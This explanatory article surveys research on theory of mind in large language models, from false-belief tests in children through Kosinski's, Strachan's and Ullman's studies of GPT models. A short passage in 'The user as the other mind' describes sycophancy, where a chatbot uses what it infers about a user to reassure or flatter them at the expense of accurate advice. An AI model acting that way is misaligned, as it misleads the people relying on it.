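# Theory of mind in large language models: whether it emerges from training, and how it can be used to influence users

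## What theory of mind means and how psychologists test for it

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to explain or predict what they do. For example, people use it when they see a neighbour patting her pockets at her front door and conclude that she thinks she has lost her keys. Psychologists have studied the ability in apes, infants, children and adults since the late 1970s, mostly with short stories about a character who is wrong about something. More recently, researchers have given the same stories to large language models, which produce text by predicting what comes next and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

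Language models pass many of these tests, though nobody trained them to. Researchers disagree about whether the models have a general ability, have a partial skill that comes with learning language, or are matching familiar test patterns. A separate dispute is over whether chatbots use what they infer about users to please them and keep them talking. Psychologists were arguing about what the tests measure long before anyone gave them to a chatbot, and much of that argument applies to language models too.

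### From a chimpanzee to a false belief

The term comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether a chimpanzee has a theory of mind. They called it a theory because mental states can't be observed directly, and because anyone who infers them can use them to predict behaviour. Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee who had spent years in laboratory studies. She watched short videos of a person in a cage trying to reach bananas that hung overhead, lay outside the bars, or sat behind a box. In one video, the box was full of cement blocks. A trainer paused each video, handed her two photographs, one of which showed the solution, and left the room to avoid giving the answer away. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors came on the video with the cement blocks.

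Premack and Woodruff thought Sarah attributed both a purpose (he wants the banana) and knowledge (he knows how to get it) to the actor. They also considered three other explanations. Sarah could not have been matching objects in the photograph to objects in the video, because every scene contained the same objects. She might have been completing a familiar sequence by picking the picture that usually comes next, and they conceded that this experiment alone could not exclude that. Or she might have chosen what she herself would do in the cage, which would require her to attribute a goal to the actor but no knowledge. The sequence explanation is especially relevant to language models because they learn to complete sequences with whatever usually comes next.

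The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1978), in *Beliefs about Beliefs*, was among the commentators who saw a deeper problem, which Bloom and German (2000) illustrate in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*. Suppose a hungry man is looking for food and there is chocolate in a basket. An observer who knows where the chocolate is can predict that he will look in the basket without thinking about his mind. As long as a belief is true, the belief and the facts lead to the same prediction. The predictions differ only when the belief is false, so a convincing test needs a character who is mistaken. Dennett also suggested looking for spontaneous reactions, such as laughter, according to the notes to *An Intellectualist Fossil*, an episode of the podcast Neurodiving. Psychologists mostly adopted the false belief test instead.

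Wimmer and Perner (1983), in *Beliefs about beliefs*, turned the argument into an experiment for children. In the best-known version, a boy called Maxi leaves chocolate in the blue cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother uses some of it and puts the rest in the green cupboard. Children are then asked where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes home. The right answer is the blue cupboard, because he still believes the chocolate is there. This unexpected-transfer story is the most common form of the false-belief task, which tests whether someone can predict what a character will think or do when the character's belief is false.

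Each child in the study heard two such stories. None of the 3- to 4-year-olds got both right, compared with 57% of the 4- to 6-year-olds and 86% of the 6- to 9-year-olds. The youngest children were pointing to where the chocolate really was, not guessing, since a child guessing between two cupboards would get both stories right a quarter of the time. Forgetting explains little of the failure, because the 4- to 6-year-olds who answered wrongly had forgotten the original location in only about 20% of cases. Wimmer and Perner also tested what children expected when the character wanted to mislead a rival about where the object was. Children who had passed the first test worked out 85% of the time that the character, who was wrong about the object's location, would send the rival to the place where it really was.

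Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, simplified the story into the form most people know. A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Another doll, Anne, moves it to her box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks where she will look. The experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where it was at first, and every child in the study answered both questions correctly. On the question about Sally, 23 of 27 typically developing preschoolers and 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome passed, but only 4 of 20 autistic children did. The autistic children had a higher average mental age than the children with Down's syndrome. The 16 autistic children who failed all pointed to where the marble really was, including on a second run in which it ended up in the experimenter's pocket.

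Those extra questions show that a child followed the story, but a child who uses a rule such as "say the first place" would also answer them all correctly and pass. The true-belief control catches that child by changing the story so that the character knows the facts. Maxi stays in the kitchen and watches his mother move the chocolate, so the right answer is now the green cupboard, and anyone who says "blue" in both versions is answering by rote.

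The other standard design is the unexpected-contents story. *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief* (Perner, Leekam and Wimmer, 1987) used the original version, known as the Smarties task after the British sweets that come in a cardboard tube. *Pulling smarties out of a bag* (Barreau and Morton, 1999) later analysed the task as a problem of how young children recall their own past beliefs. In a version with a crayon box, a child sees the box, expects crayons, opens it and finds candies. The experimenter then asks what Mary, who has never looked inside, will think is in there, and the right answer is crayons. In the true-belief control, Mary looks inside before the question, so the right answer is candies. The experimenter can also ask what the child thought was in the box before opening it, and many 3-year-olds say they had thought it held candies all along.

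In *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001) pooled 178 studies with 591 test conditions. To fit one line across ages, they converted the proportion of correct answers, p, into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero when a child is as likely to be right as wrong. Children reached that point at about 44 months, having done worse than chance up to about 41 months, and did better than chance from about 48 months. Each year multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.94, so a group at 50% at 44 months would be at about 75% a year later. Transfer stories and contents stories were equally hard. Children also found their own past false beliefs as hard to identify as other people's, which is odd if people first learn theory of mind by looking inward.

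Children answered in much the same way whether the experimenter asked where Maxi would look for the chocolate or where he *thinks* it is. This choice of wording does, however, affect how language models answer.

Older children and adults are given harder tests. Some involve second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about someone else's beliefs. Suppose Maxi secretly watches through the window as his mother moves the chocolate from the blue cupboard to the green one. He will go to the green cupboard, but his mother thinks he believes the chocolate is still in the blue one. A second-order question would be where she expects him to look. Beliefs can be nested further in principle, though Premack and Woodruff remarked that people become uncomfortable at about four steps. In the faux pas test, a character unknowingly says something hurtful or awkward, such as criticising a friend's curtains without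 knowing that the friend has just bought them. The reader has to spot the blunder and explain why the speaker made it. The Strange Stories test consists of short scenes in which someone says something that is not literally true, such as a white lie, a joke or a bluff, and the reader has to explain why.

### What the tests measure in people

Bloom and German argued that psychologists should stop using the false-belief task as *the* test of theory of mind, and their argument still shapes the debate. One of their reasons was that passing takes much more than an understanding of belief. A child has to follow two characters, work out that Sally could not have seen the object being moved, remember both locations, and understand that the question is where Sally will look, not where she should. The child also has to resist answering with the object's real location.

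Their best evidence comes from tasks that keep this load but don't involve false beliefs. In the false-photograph task, someone photographs a scene, the scene changes, and the child has to report what the picture shows. In the screens task, an experimenter hides a box with a marble in it behind a screen, moves another marble around in a replica set out in front, and asks where the marble behind the screen is. Ordinary 3-year-olds fail both tasks, so their failure on Sally-Anne alone doesn't show that they have a specific difficulty with beliefs. Older autistic children pass both but still fail Sally-Anne, so their difficulty does seem specific to beliefs.

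The other part of the case is that children who fail the task plainly do reason about minds. In one experiment that Bloom and German describe, 2-year-olds saw someone put a toy on a high shelf while their parent was either in the room or away. When they later asked the parent for help, they named the toy and pointed to its place more often if the parent had been away. A test that classifies such a child as having no theory of mind is too narrow. Bloom and German thought that failing the task reveals little but passing it is informative, and that a chimpanzee passing would be big news. Drawing conclusions from a pass is reasonable for a chimpanzee, but much less safe for a language model whose training data may include the story and its answer many times.

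Defenders of the task have answers to these criticisms. Perner, Leekam and Wimmer tested whether 3-year-olds fail because they forget the facts, miss the expectation that produces the false belief, or misunderstand the question. Younger 3-year-olds still failed after the experimenters had addressed each of these problems. Wellman and colleagues found that the odds of a right answer about doubled when the move was presented as a trick on the character, when the child took part in it, or when the character's state of mind was made more conspicuous. But these changes helped at every age, and children still shifted from wrong to right answers as they got older. Wellman and colleagues interpreted this shift as a real conceptual change during the preschool years.

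Later work has challenged that reading. Medical Xpress' *How to pass the false-belief task before your fourth birthday* (2012) reports an experiment in which Paula Rubio-Fernández and Bart Geurts gave 3-year-olds both the Smarties task and a streamlined story with toy figures that interrupted the child's tracking of the character as little as possible. On the streamlined task, 80% passed, compared with 22.7% on the Smarties task. That difference is far larger than one would expect from a change of format based on the meta-analysis, but it comes from one set of experiments, whereas the meta-analysis covers several hundred conditions.

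Infant studies drop verbal questions altogether. Experimenters typically record where an infant looks, or for how long, when a person with a false belief acts. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) summarise the debate over these studies in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*. Rose Scott and Renée Baillargeon hold that children under two can pass false-belief tests that don't rely on complex language, while others, including Cecilia Heyes, hold that only a test in language can establish that anyone understands false belief. The debate is unresolved, and it matters for language models because if infants track beliefs before they can talk, people get at least some of this ability from a source other than language, and a text-trained model has no access to that source.

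Some children also fail the true-belief control, which one would expect to be very easy. In *True or False*, Fabricius, Boyer and colleagues tested 188 children across three studies, and in the first, success followed a U shape with age: 3-year-olds passed true-belief tasks, 4- and 5-year-olds failed, and older children passed again. They propose that the middle group has no concept of belief yet and relies on a shortcut, "perceptual access reasoning": people who can see a thing get it right, and people who cannot see it get it wrong. When there are only two cupboards, this shortcut produces the correct answer on false-belief tasks. It fails on the true-belief task because Maxi, who saw the move but then went out, can no longer see inside the cupboard, so the child expects him to choose the wrong one. With three locations, "wrong" could mean either of two places, so the shortcut predicts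 that children will sometimes pick the irrelevant one. *Perceptual access reasoning*, a philosophical paper on the hypothesis, cites evidence that children of this age often do.

A less dramatic explanation is that an older child finds it odd for an adult to ask something so obvious, and suspects a trick. Adults presumably understand belief, yet they too seem to find the true-belief versions slightly harder than the false-belief ones, as Kouwenhoven and colleagues note. Either way, passing false-belief stories alone is weak evidence of theory of mind, even in humans, and researchers who leave out the true-belief control cannot tell the ability from a shortcut.

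Researchers also disagree about how valid the tests are. If several tests all measure theory of mind, people who do well on one should do well on the others (convergent validity), and their scores should predict how they manage in real social life (predictive validity). Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, cite reviews that find both limited in humans, and report that some critics now doubt whether theory of mind is a single thing. Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026) are more positive, citing other work that documents correlations between false-belief scores and real abilities such as detecting lies. The two summaries therefore conflict on real-world prediction. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also mention high test-retest reliability, but this means only that a child who passes the test once will probably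 pass it again a week later. It is safest to treat a false-belief score as a measure of sensitivity to what a character knows, as Rivière and colleagues do, and to require evidence from other tasks for claims about broader social understanding.

### Language and belief in children

Children with better language skills tend to do better on false-belief tasks. A meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.43 between language scores and theory-of-mind scores, which is substantial for developmental psychology but leaves over 80% of the variation unexplained. Part of the correlation must be trivial, since a verbal test also tests comprehension. The more interesting explanations involve specific parts of language.

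Vocabulary is one link between language and theory of mind. Nobody can point at a belief, so children have to learn "think", "know" and "believe" from how people use them, and 4-year-olds who understand these verbs do better on the tests. Grammar is another link. In "Maxi thinks the chocolate is in the blue cupboard", the part after "thinks" is called a sentence complement, and the whole sentence is true even though the complement is false. A child who has mastered this construction can use it to keep someone's mistaken belief separate from the facts. Kouwenhoven and colleagues describe the links between false-belief performance and language forms like these, including negation, as causal as well as correlational.

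Conversation also seems to matter. Taking part in family talk predicts children's scores, and deaf children of hearing parents, who often share little language with their parents in their first years, tend to score lower. That finding is hard to explain if the ability matures on its own schedule. It does not show that language is sufficient, because these children also miss a good deal of social interaction. The two are almost impossible to separate in a human child, which is why some psychologists are interested in models trained only on text, which learn from language without any social interaction.

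### How researchers train, inspect and score a language model

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text, split into words and word fragments called tokens, and returns a probability for every token that might come next.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model receives a very large amount of text and at each position assigns some probability p to the token that actually follows. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the average of −log p, so that the model assigns higher probability to the actual next token. This objective includes no term for beliefs or minds. Developers can save copies of the model during pretraining, called checkpoints, which researchers can later test to see when an ability appears. Pretraining produces a base model, which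 continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

Post-training turns a language model into an assistant. Developers usually begin by training the model on example answers (supervised fine-tuning). Many then use preference training, in which people, or other models in their place, compare answers, and the model is trained to produce the higher-rated kind more often. Some developers add training on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics, to produce "reasoning" models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Kouwenhoven and colleagues point out that the makers of OLMo 2, a fully open model family that several studies in this field rely on, used all of these stages, while other developers stopped at supervised fine-tuning.

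Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity, the long list of numbers that each layer produces for each token as the model processes text. A probe is a simple classifier that tests whether some information can be read from that activity. To find out whether a model represents the fact that Maxi missed the move, a researcher runs it on many stories and records the activity. Maxi is absent during the move in half of the stories and watches it in the other half. The researcher trains the probe to tell the two kinds of story apart from the activity, then tests it on stories it has never seen. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains the information, but the model may not use it.

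Steering addresses that gap. The researcher averages the activity over each half of the stories and subtracts one average from the other to get a direction, v. While the model runs on a new story, the researcher replaces its activity h with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the push, and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, activity along that direction influences behaviour. However, a strong enough push will disrupt almost any model, so a changed answer is weak evidence unless the change is specific.

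Researchers can score a model on a story in two ways. One is to read its written answer. This is what a user would see, and it lets a reasoning model reason before answering, but someone has to mark the answers, and a base model may not give one. The other is to end the story mid-sentence and compare the probabilities that the model gives to set answers. Rivière and colleagues compute log₂(p(start) / p(end)), where "start" is the object's original location and "end" its final one. If a model gives "blue" (the start) a probability of 0.30 and "green" (the end) 0.15, the score is log₂ 2 = 1. A score above zero counts as correct when Maxi has a false belief and as wrong when he has a true one. This method works on base models and detects small differences. However, it compares only two words, neither of which the model might have produced unprompted, and it requires access to probabilities that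 companies often keep private.

Both 2026 papers use 192 passages that Sean Trott and colleagues wrote in 2023, with 12 stories in 16 versions each. Half the versions are true-belief controls. The last line names a mental state in half the versions (an explicit cue) and only an action in the other half (an implicit cue). The versions otherwise differ only in the order in which they mention the two places, so that a model cannot score well by repeating the most recent one. The main versions of Maxi's story would look like this.

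| Maxi's knowledge | Cue | Last line of the story | Correct ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief (he was away) | Explicit | Maxi thinks the chocolate is in the… | blue cupboard |
| False belief (he was away) | Implicit | Maxi goes to get the chocolate from the… | blue cupboard |
| True belief (he watched) | Explicit | Maxi thinks the chocolate is in the… | green cupboard |
| True belief (he watched) | Implicit | Maxi goes to get the chocolate from the… | green cupboard |

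A model that always favours the original location scores 100% on the top two rows, 0% on the bottom two and 50% overall, which is chance. Human readers answered 83% of the false-belief questions correctly.

### The user as the other mind

All of these tests concern a character in a story, but a chatbot also exchanges messages with a real person, and people reveal a lot about themselves when they write. A message such as "my landlord is keeping my deposit again and I honestly can't deal with this" suggests a tenant, probably not a lawyer, who has had this trouble before and is upset. A user model is what a language model has inferred about the person writing to it. Researchers can ask the model for these inferences or use a probe to read them from its internal activity, and the two results may differ.

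A chatbot might use such an inference to explain tenancy law in plainer words, or to assure the tenant that the landlord has no case because an upset tenant would like to hear that. Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or reassuring a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Researchers call it social sycophancy when the chatbot affirms the user's feelings, actions or way of framing a situation rather than a factual claim. Social sycophancy is harder to detect because there is often no fact to check the answer against. A chatbot can be sycophantic without a user model, for example by praising everyone equally.

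## The case that the ability emerged from learning to predict text

Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the next token, so if a pretrained model can track beliefs, nobody put that skill there on purpose. The best-known argument that this has happened is *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), by Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford University. Kosinski notes that human language is full of descriptions of mental states and of characters who believe different things. A model would predict such text better if it kept track of who believes what. His example is the sentence "Virginie believes that Floriane thinks that Akasha is happy." To interpret it, a reader needs to know what believing is and that people's beliefs can differ from each other and from reality.

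Suppose Maxi comes home for his chocolate in a story, and the next word is "blue". A model that ignores what Maxi saw might split its probability evenly between the two cupboards, for a training penalty of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. A model that keeps track of what he saw might give "blue" a probability of 0.9, for a penalty of about 0.11. Training favours whatever lowers the average penalty, and keeping track of what people think helps predict a lot of text, because what they say and do depends on it.

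A model would therefore benefit from tracking beliefs, but it may not do so, because training also favours a crude rule, such as "characters look where they left things", if the rule lowers the penalty almost as much. To support the idea that models do learn to track beliefs, Kosinski pointed out that image-recognition networks had learned to count, and language models had learned arithmetic and translation, without their developers intending it. He also cited the links between language and theory of mind in children, and the overlap between the brain regions that handle the two. This evidence makes the idea plausible, but he needed test results to support it.

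### Forty tasks with sixteen questions each

Kosinski revised the study twice in response to reviewers and retitled it *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023). The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it in November 2024. The final version has 20 unexpected-contents tasks and 20 unexpected-transfer tasks. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the original stories in August 2021, and the models' training data ended before September 2021, so the models are unlikely to have seen these particular stories.

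Each task consists of a false-belief story and three true-belief controls. In one of the transfer tasks, John puts a cat in a basket and Mark later moves it to a box. The model must complete two sentences, one about where the cat is ("The cat jumps out of the…") and one about what John believes ("John will look for the cat in the…").

| Version of the story | Where the cat is | Where John will look |
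|---|---|---|
| John is away when Mark moves the cat | box | basket |
| John is in the room when Mark moves the cat | box | box |
| John is away, but Mark calls and tells him about the move | box | box |
| John is away, and Mark puts the cat back in the basket | basket | basket |

Kosinski then swapped the box and the basket in all four versions, which gave eight scenarios and sixteen prompts per task. A model solved a task only if it got all sixteen right. The 40 tasks had 640 prompts in total.

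A model that picked between the two words at random would solve a given task with probability (1/2)¹⁶, or 1 in 65,536, and its chance of solving at least one of the 40 would be about 1 in 1,600. A more realistic guesser would understand the story and guess only about John, which takes eight guesses per task. Its chance of solving a given task would be 1 in 256, and it would most likely solve none of the 40.

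Simple rules do no better. A model that always names the cat's real location gets 14 of the 16 prompts right but solves no tasks. Fabricius and colleagues suspect that 4- and 5-year-olds use a shortcut, assuming that people who cannot see an object are wrong about it. That shortcut fails when John watches the move and then goes to work. A rule like "people act on the last thing they saw or heard about the object" does pass. It could be called a shortcut too, but it also describes much of what tracking a belief involves.

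### What the models scored, and what the controls changed

Most of the older or smaller models failed every task. OpenAI released davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, in November 2022 and ChatGPT-3.5-turbo the following March, and each of them solved 20%. The June 2023 version of ChatGPT-4 solved 75% (95% confidence interval: 66% to 84%), which Kosinski compared with the performance of six-year-olds. The comparison is loose because the models faced a stricter standard. The children's figure is an average from the meta-analysis by Wellman and colleagues, whose studies did not require sixteen right answers in a row.

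The first version of the study, from February 2023, made a bolder claim about a weaker model, reporting that davinci-003 solved 93% of the tasks, at the level of nine-year-olds. To check that the model was not just counting words, Kosinski shuffled the words of two of the stories 10,000 times each, and davinci-003 rarely produced the right pattern of answers to the shuffled text. But each task had only six questions and no separate true-belief stories, so a model that always expected the character to be wrong could still have passed.

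In the final paper, davinci-003 initially solved 90% of the tasks, or 36 of 40. Its score fell to 60% after Kosinski rewrote the stories to remove possible clues to the answers, and to 20% after he added the true-belief controls. The same changes lowered ChatGPT-4's score from 95% to 75%. Kosinski concluded that the older model had often relied on something superficial and that the newer one was more robust.

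Some of davinci-003's second drop is expected because the controls raised the number of prompts per task from four to sixteen, and the model had to answer all of them correctly to pass. If its errors were independent and equally likely on every prompt, a 60% pass rate on four prompts would predict 0.6⁴, or 13%, on sixteen, which is below the 20% it scored. Real errors tend to cluster in particular stories, so the true expectation is higher than 13%, but the drop alone does not show that the model was answering by rote. Under the same assumptions, ChatGPT-4's 75% pass rate corresponds to getting about 98% of individual prompts right.

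ChatGPT-4's completions also changed at the right points when Kosinski revealed a story one sentence at a time. In one contents story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". After the first sentence, which says only that the bag holds popcorn, the model almost always had Sam tell a friend she had found popcorn. "Chocolate" became more likely as the story mentioned the false label, and the model settled on it once it was clear that Sam had not looked inside. Among the printed examples, the model did worst on the control in which Sam opens the bag and looks, where it still had her report chocolate 11.5% of the time.

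ChatGPT-4 solved 90% of the contents tasks but only 60% of the transfer tasks, whereas children find the two equally hard. Kosinski put more weight on the correlation between the two kinds of task across the eleven models, which was 0.98, and suggested that a single ability, such as detecting false beliefs, underlies both. This is weak evidence because most of the models scored zero on both and the newest scored high on both, so almost any two language tests would correlate strongly across this group.

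Kosinski has a better reply to the charge of memorisation. Even if a model had seen similar stories, it would still have to adapt the remembered answer to three control versions and four reversed versions of each task. He also said that his argument depends on some exposure, since the ability is supposed to come from reading stories about people with false beliefs. The dispute is therefore over how well the models generalise from those stories. The Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman altered two of the test stories, and davinci-003 failed the altered versions. Kosinski answered that a few failures cannot show how many tasks a model can solve, and that a model might fail a story about a transparent container because it doesn't understand transparency.

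In the early version, Kosinski also asked how psychologists can be sure that children don't pass the tests using the same patterns in language that sceptics say let models pass without theory of mind. Test scores alone can't rule this out, but psychologists have other evidence about children, such as the 2-year-olds who took account of whether a parent had seen where a toy went. In 2023, there was little comparable evidence for language models.

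The study also does not isolate text prediction as the cause. Three of the GPT-3 models have the same estimated size, 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), yet the one from 2020 solved none of the tasks, the one from January 2022 solved 5% and davinci-003 solved 20%. Size does not explain this improvement, and outsiders could not see what else OpenAI had changed. ChatGPT-4 had also been through post-training. To separate the effects of text prediction from those of post-training, researchers need a model whose developers publish its checkpoints, the copies saved at different points in training.

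### A wider set of tests, with people for comparison

False-belief stories test only a narrow part of social understanding. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B five kinds of test and compared their answers with those of people. The tests covered false-belief stories, faux pas, the Strange Stories, irony and hints. In a typical hint, a friend by a closed window remarks that it's a bit hot, and the reader has to see that she wants the window open. The researchers ran each test on each model in 15 separate sessions during 2023. The study and its follow-ups involved 1,907 people.

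| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | same as people | same as people | same as people |
| Irony | better | worse | worse |
| Hints | better | same as people | worse |
| Strange Stories | better | same as people | worse |
| Faux pas | worse | much worse | better |

Strachan and colleagues also wrote new items for every published test, in case the models had memorised the old ones. Only GPT-3.5 did worse on the new items, and only on the faux pas test, where its scores were already close to the bottom.

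The false-belief result is the least informative, because people and models all scored near the maximum. The true-belief control was also easier than Kosinski's. The second character moves a different object, so the first character is right to look in the original place, and a model that always names the original place would pass both versions. The GPT models did poorly on altered stories with transparent containers and similar changes, as they had in Ullman's tests. However, Strachan and colleagues gave the same stories to 757 people, who failed half of them, which is a good reason not to assume that people do well on altered stories.

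The faux pas result is the most informative. In one story, Lisa criticises new curtains to their owner, Jill. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and only "no" counts as correct. GPT-4 recognised that Jill would be hurt, but said the story did not make clear what Lisa knew. Across both GPT models, only two of 349 responses said the speaker knew.

Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. The models might be unable to infer what Lisa knew, they might come up with several possibilities but be unable to rank them, or they might rank them correctly but decline to commit to an answer. When the researchers asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered every item correctly and GPT-3.5 improved a great deal, which favours the last explanation. The researchers suggest that training against made-up claims had left the models reluctant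 to go beyond the text, but they could not check this because OpenAI does not release the details. If they are right, post-training can hide an ability as well as add one.

The speaker was ignorant in every story so far, so a model that always answered "didn't know" would have been right every time. Strachan and colleagues wrote six new stories, each in three versions. One version suggested that the speaker didn't know, one suggested that the speaker did, and one suggested neither. GPT-4's answers shifted with the version, as people's did. In the neutral version, it said it was unsure in 42 of 90 responses, which is a sensible answer. LLaMA2-70B answered the neutral version in much the same way as the version where the speaker knew, and it reported an offensive remark in every story, including those without one. LLaMA2-70B had appeared to outperform people on faux pas probably because it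 was biased towards assuming ignorance.

### Beliefs about beliefs about beliefs

If theory of mind comes from mastering language, a model that handles deeply nested sentences well might also do well on deeply nested beliefs. Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) tested this on models from 2023 in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*. They count the reader's own judgement as the first order, so the question about Sally's marble is order two, and the question about what Maxi's mother expects is order three. An example of order six would be "Anna thinks that Ben hopes that Carla knows that Dev believes that Elsa is angry". Earlier studies found that most adults can manage about five orders.

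The researchers wrote seven stories of about 200 words, each with twenty true-or-false statements. Ten statements per story concern mental states, at orders two to six. The other ten concern facts and have a matching number of clauses, to check whether wrong answers come just from losing track of a long sentence. The researchers collected 29,259 responses from people in the UK, each of whom judged a single statement. They tested the models by comparing the probabilities each one gave to "true" and "false" as the next word.

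GPT-4 matched adults on the mental-state statements overall, and Google's Flan-PaLM came close. GPT-4 did better than adults at order six, but that result rests on only fourteen statements, two for each story, and guessing would get about half of them right. Street and colleagues conclude that size and later training work together. PaLM, which has the same 540 billion parameters as Flan-PaLM but lacks its extra training on following instructions, did not come near adult scores. This complicates the argument that the ability is a by-product of learning to predict text. Pretraining may supply most of what a model needs, but some of the best scores come only after developers have trained it to answer questions. That extra training might teach the skill or only teach the model to show it.

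### Playing against an opponent

In all these tests, a model comments on other people's minds as an outside observer. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (August 2026), Sohail, Zhong and colleagues instead had models play games in which they needed to anticipate an opponent. "Mentalization" means inferring beliefs and intentions and acting on them. The researchers ran 2,099 sessions with models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek in the second half of 2025 and compared the models with 251 people.

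In the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The player is always the employee, and the employer is an algorithm that learns from the employee's choices and takes into account that the employee is also learning from the algorithm's choices. Over 150 rounds, people averaged 0.545 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1. OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 0.533, statistically indistinguishable from the human average. With ordinary instructions, the other models did much worse. DeepSeek's model scored 0.359 and shirked in almost 99% of rounds, whatever the employer did.

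Asking the models to predict the employer's move before choosing helped all of them, and raised OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 0.371 to 0.556, level with people. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also earned more with this prompt, even though its predictions were right less often than a coin toss would be. Some of its gain must therefore have come from something other than accurate prediction, perhaps from varying its choices, since the groups that switched more often generally earned more. So the improvement isn't clear evidence that the models already had the ability and weren't using it.

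The other game was rock-paper-scissors, with arbitrary letters replacing the usual names to stop models from falling back on favourite moves. There were three levels of opponent, ranging from one that did not reason about the player to one that reasoned about the player's reasoning. People and DeepSeek's model did worse as the opponent became more sophisticated. GPT-5 did better, and it outperformed people against all three.

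GPT-5's result is the best behavioural evidence here for an ability that goes beyond stories, because remembering a plot doesn't help against an opponent who adapts. The comparison with people is weaker because GPT-5 could see a written record of the last ten rounds and had no time limit, while people had to remember past rounds and choose within three or four seconds. GPT-5 also writes out its reasoning before it answers, a behaviour that comes from post-training.

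Sohail and colleagues also fitted mathematical models of strategy to the choices. In the inspection game, the strategy that best fitted both people and GPT-5 was one in which a player considers how their own moves change the opponent's expectations. But a simulation of GPT-5 using this strategy switched choices in 43% of rounds, while GPT-5 itself switched in 53%. In rock-paper-scissors, different strategies fitted people and GPT-5 best. People and GPT-5 may therefore get similar results in different ways, and Sohail and colleagues say they can't give a mechanistic explanation because the models are closed.

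### What "spontaneous" claims

Kosinski uses "spontaneous" to mean that nobody designed the ability or trained models for it directly. He expects it to come from text about people's beliefs. His claim would still hold if models had learned from thousands of Sally-Anne stories, as long as what they learned carries over to situations unlike those stories. It would be in doubt if developers had deliberately trained their models on theory-of-mind problems.

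Kosinski does not claim that language models are conscious, and he leaves open whether they have theory of mind. He starts from the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written instructions so well that outsiders take them for a speaker. Searle concluded that following instructions is not understanding. Kosinski replies that a single neuron doesn't understand anything either, but a brain does, and so would a perfect replica whose neurons were tiny Chinese Rooms. He argues that theory of mind must appear somewhere between one such neuron and the whole replica, and he invites readers to decide whether current models have reached that point. The argument makes it hard to rule a network out just because its parts are mechanical, but it gives no reason to think that a network trained on text has got that far.

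Part of the disagreement is over whether a model must only behave as people do to count as having theory of mind, or must also compute its answers as people do. Street and colleagues credit this point to Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*. Strachan told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that nobody yet has a method, or even an idea, for testing whether theory of mind exists in a model.

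The claim also doesn't require models to use the same mechanism as humans. Kosinski suggests that models and brains may have arrived at similar solutions, as insects and birds both evolved wings, but he didn't examine the inside of a model in any of his experiments. Strachan and colleagues give a reason to expect the mechanisms to differ. To say where Sally will look for her marble, a child has to set aside what they know about where it is. A language model has no body and no view of the room, so it may have no perspective of its own to set aside and may need to do less to reach the same correct answer.

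## The case that models match the patterns of the tests

Psychologists have published the Sally-Anne story, the Smarties task and their variants many times since the 1980s, nearly always with the answers, and textbooks and websites repeat them. Training data drawn from a large part of the internet probably contains many copies. A model could therefore complete a new version by recognising the usual plot, in which someone leaves, an object moves, and the person looks in the old place. Sceptics argue that a pass may show only this kind of recognition. They test for it by changing a detail that alters the right answer but leaves the story looking much the same. A model that relies on the usual plot will miss a change that a child who understands belief should notice, and will give the usual answer.

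### A transparent bag of popcorn

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made the best-known changes of this kind to two stories from the first version of Kosinski's study. In one, Sam reads the label "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn that she can't see into. Asked to complete the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of", davinci-003 correctly gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%.

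Ullman then changed the story so that the bag was made of transparent plastic and its contents were visible. Sam can now see the popcorn, so she should believe that the bag holds popcorn. The model gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% and "popcorn" 0%. It also failed three other versions of this story and four versions of the story about John, Mark and the cat.

| Change to the story | Right answer | davinci-003's answer |
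|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | popcorn | chocolate (95%) |
| Sam cannot read | no reason to think chocolate | chocolate (98%) |
| A friend has told Sam it is popcorn, and she believes the friend | popcorn | chocolate (97%) |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | popcorn | chocolate (87%) |
| The cat's containers are transparent | the new container | the old one (94%) |
| The cat sits *on* the containers, and John looks around the room | the new container | the old one (97%) |
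| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | the new container | the old one (97%) |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | the new container | the old one (99%) |

The failures on Sam's own label and on Mark are the hardest to excuse. Both characters know the real situation because they created it, so the model doesn't have to work out what anyone can see.

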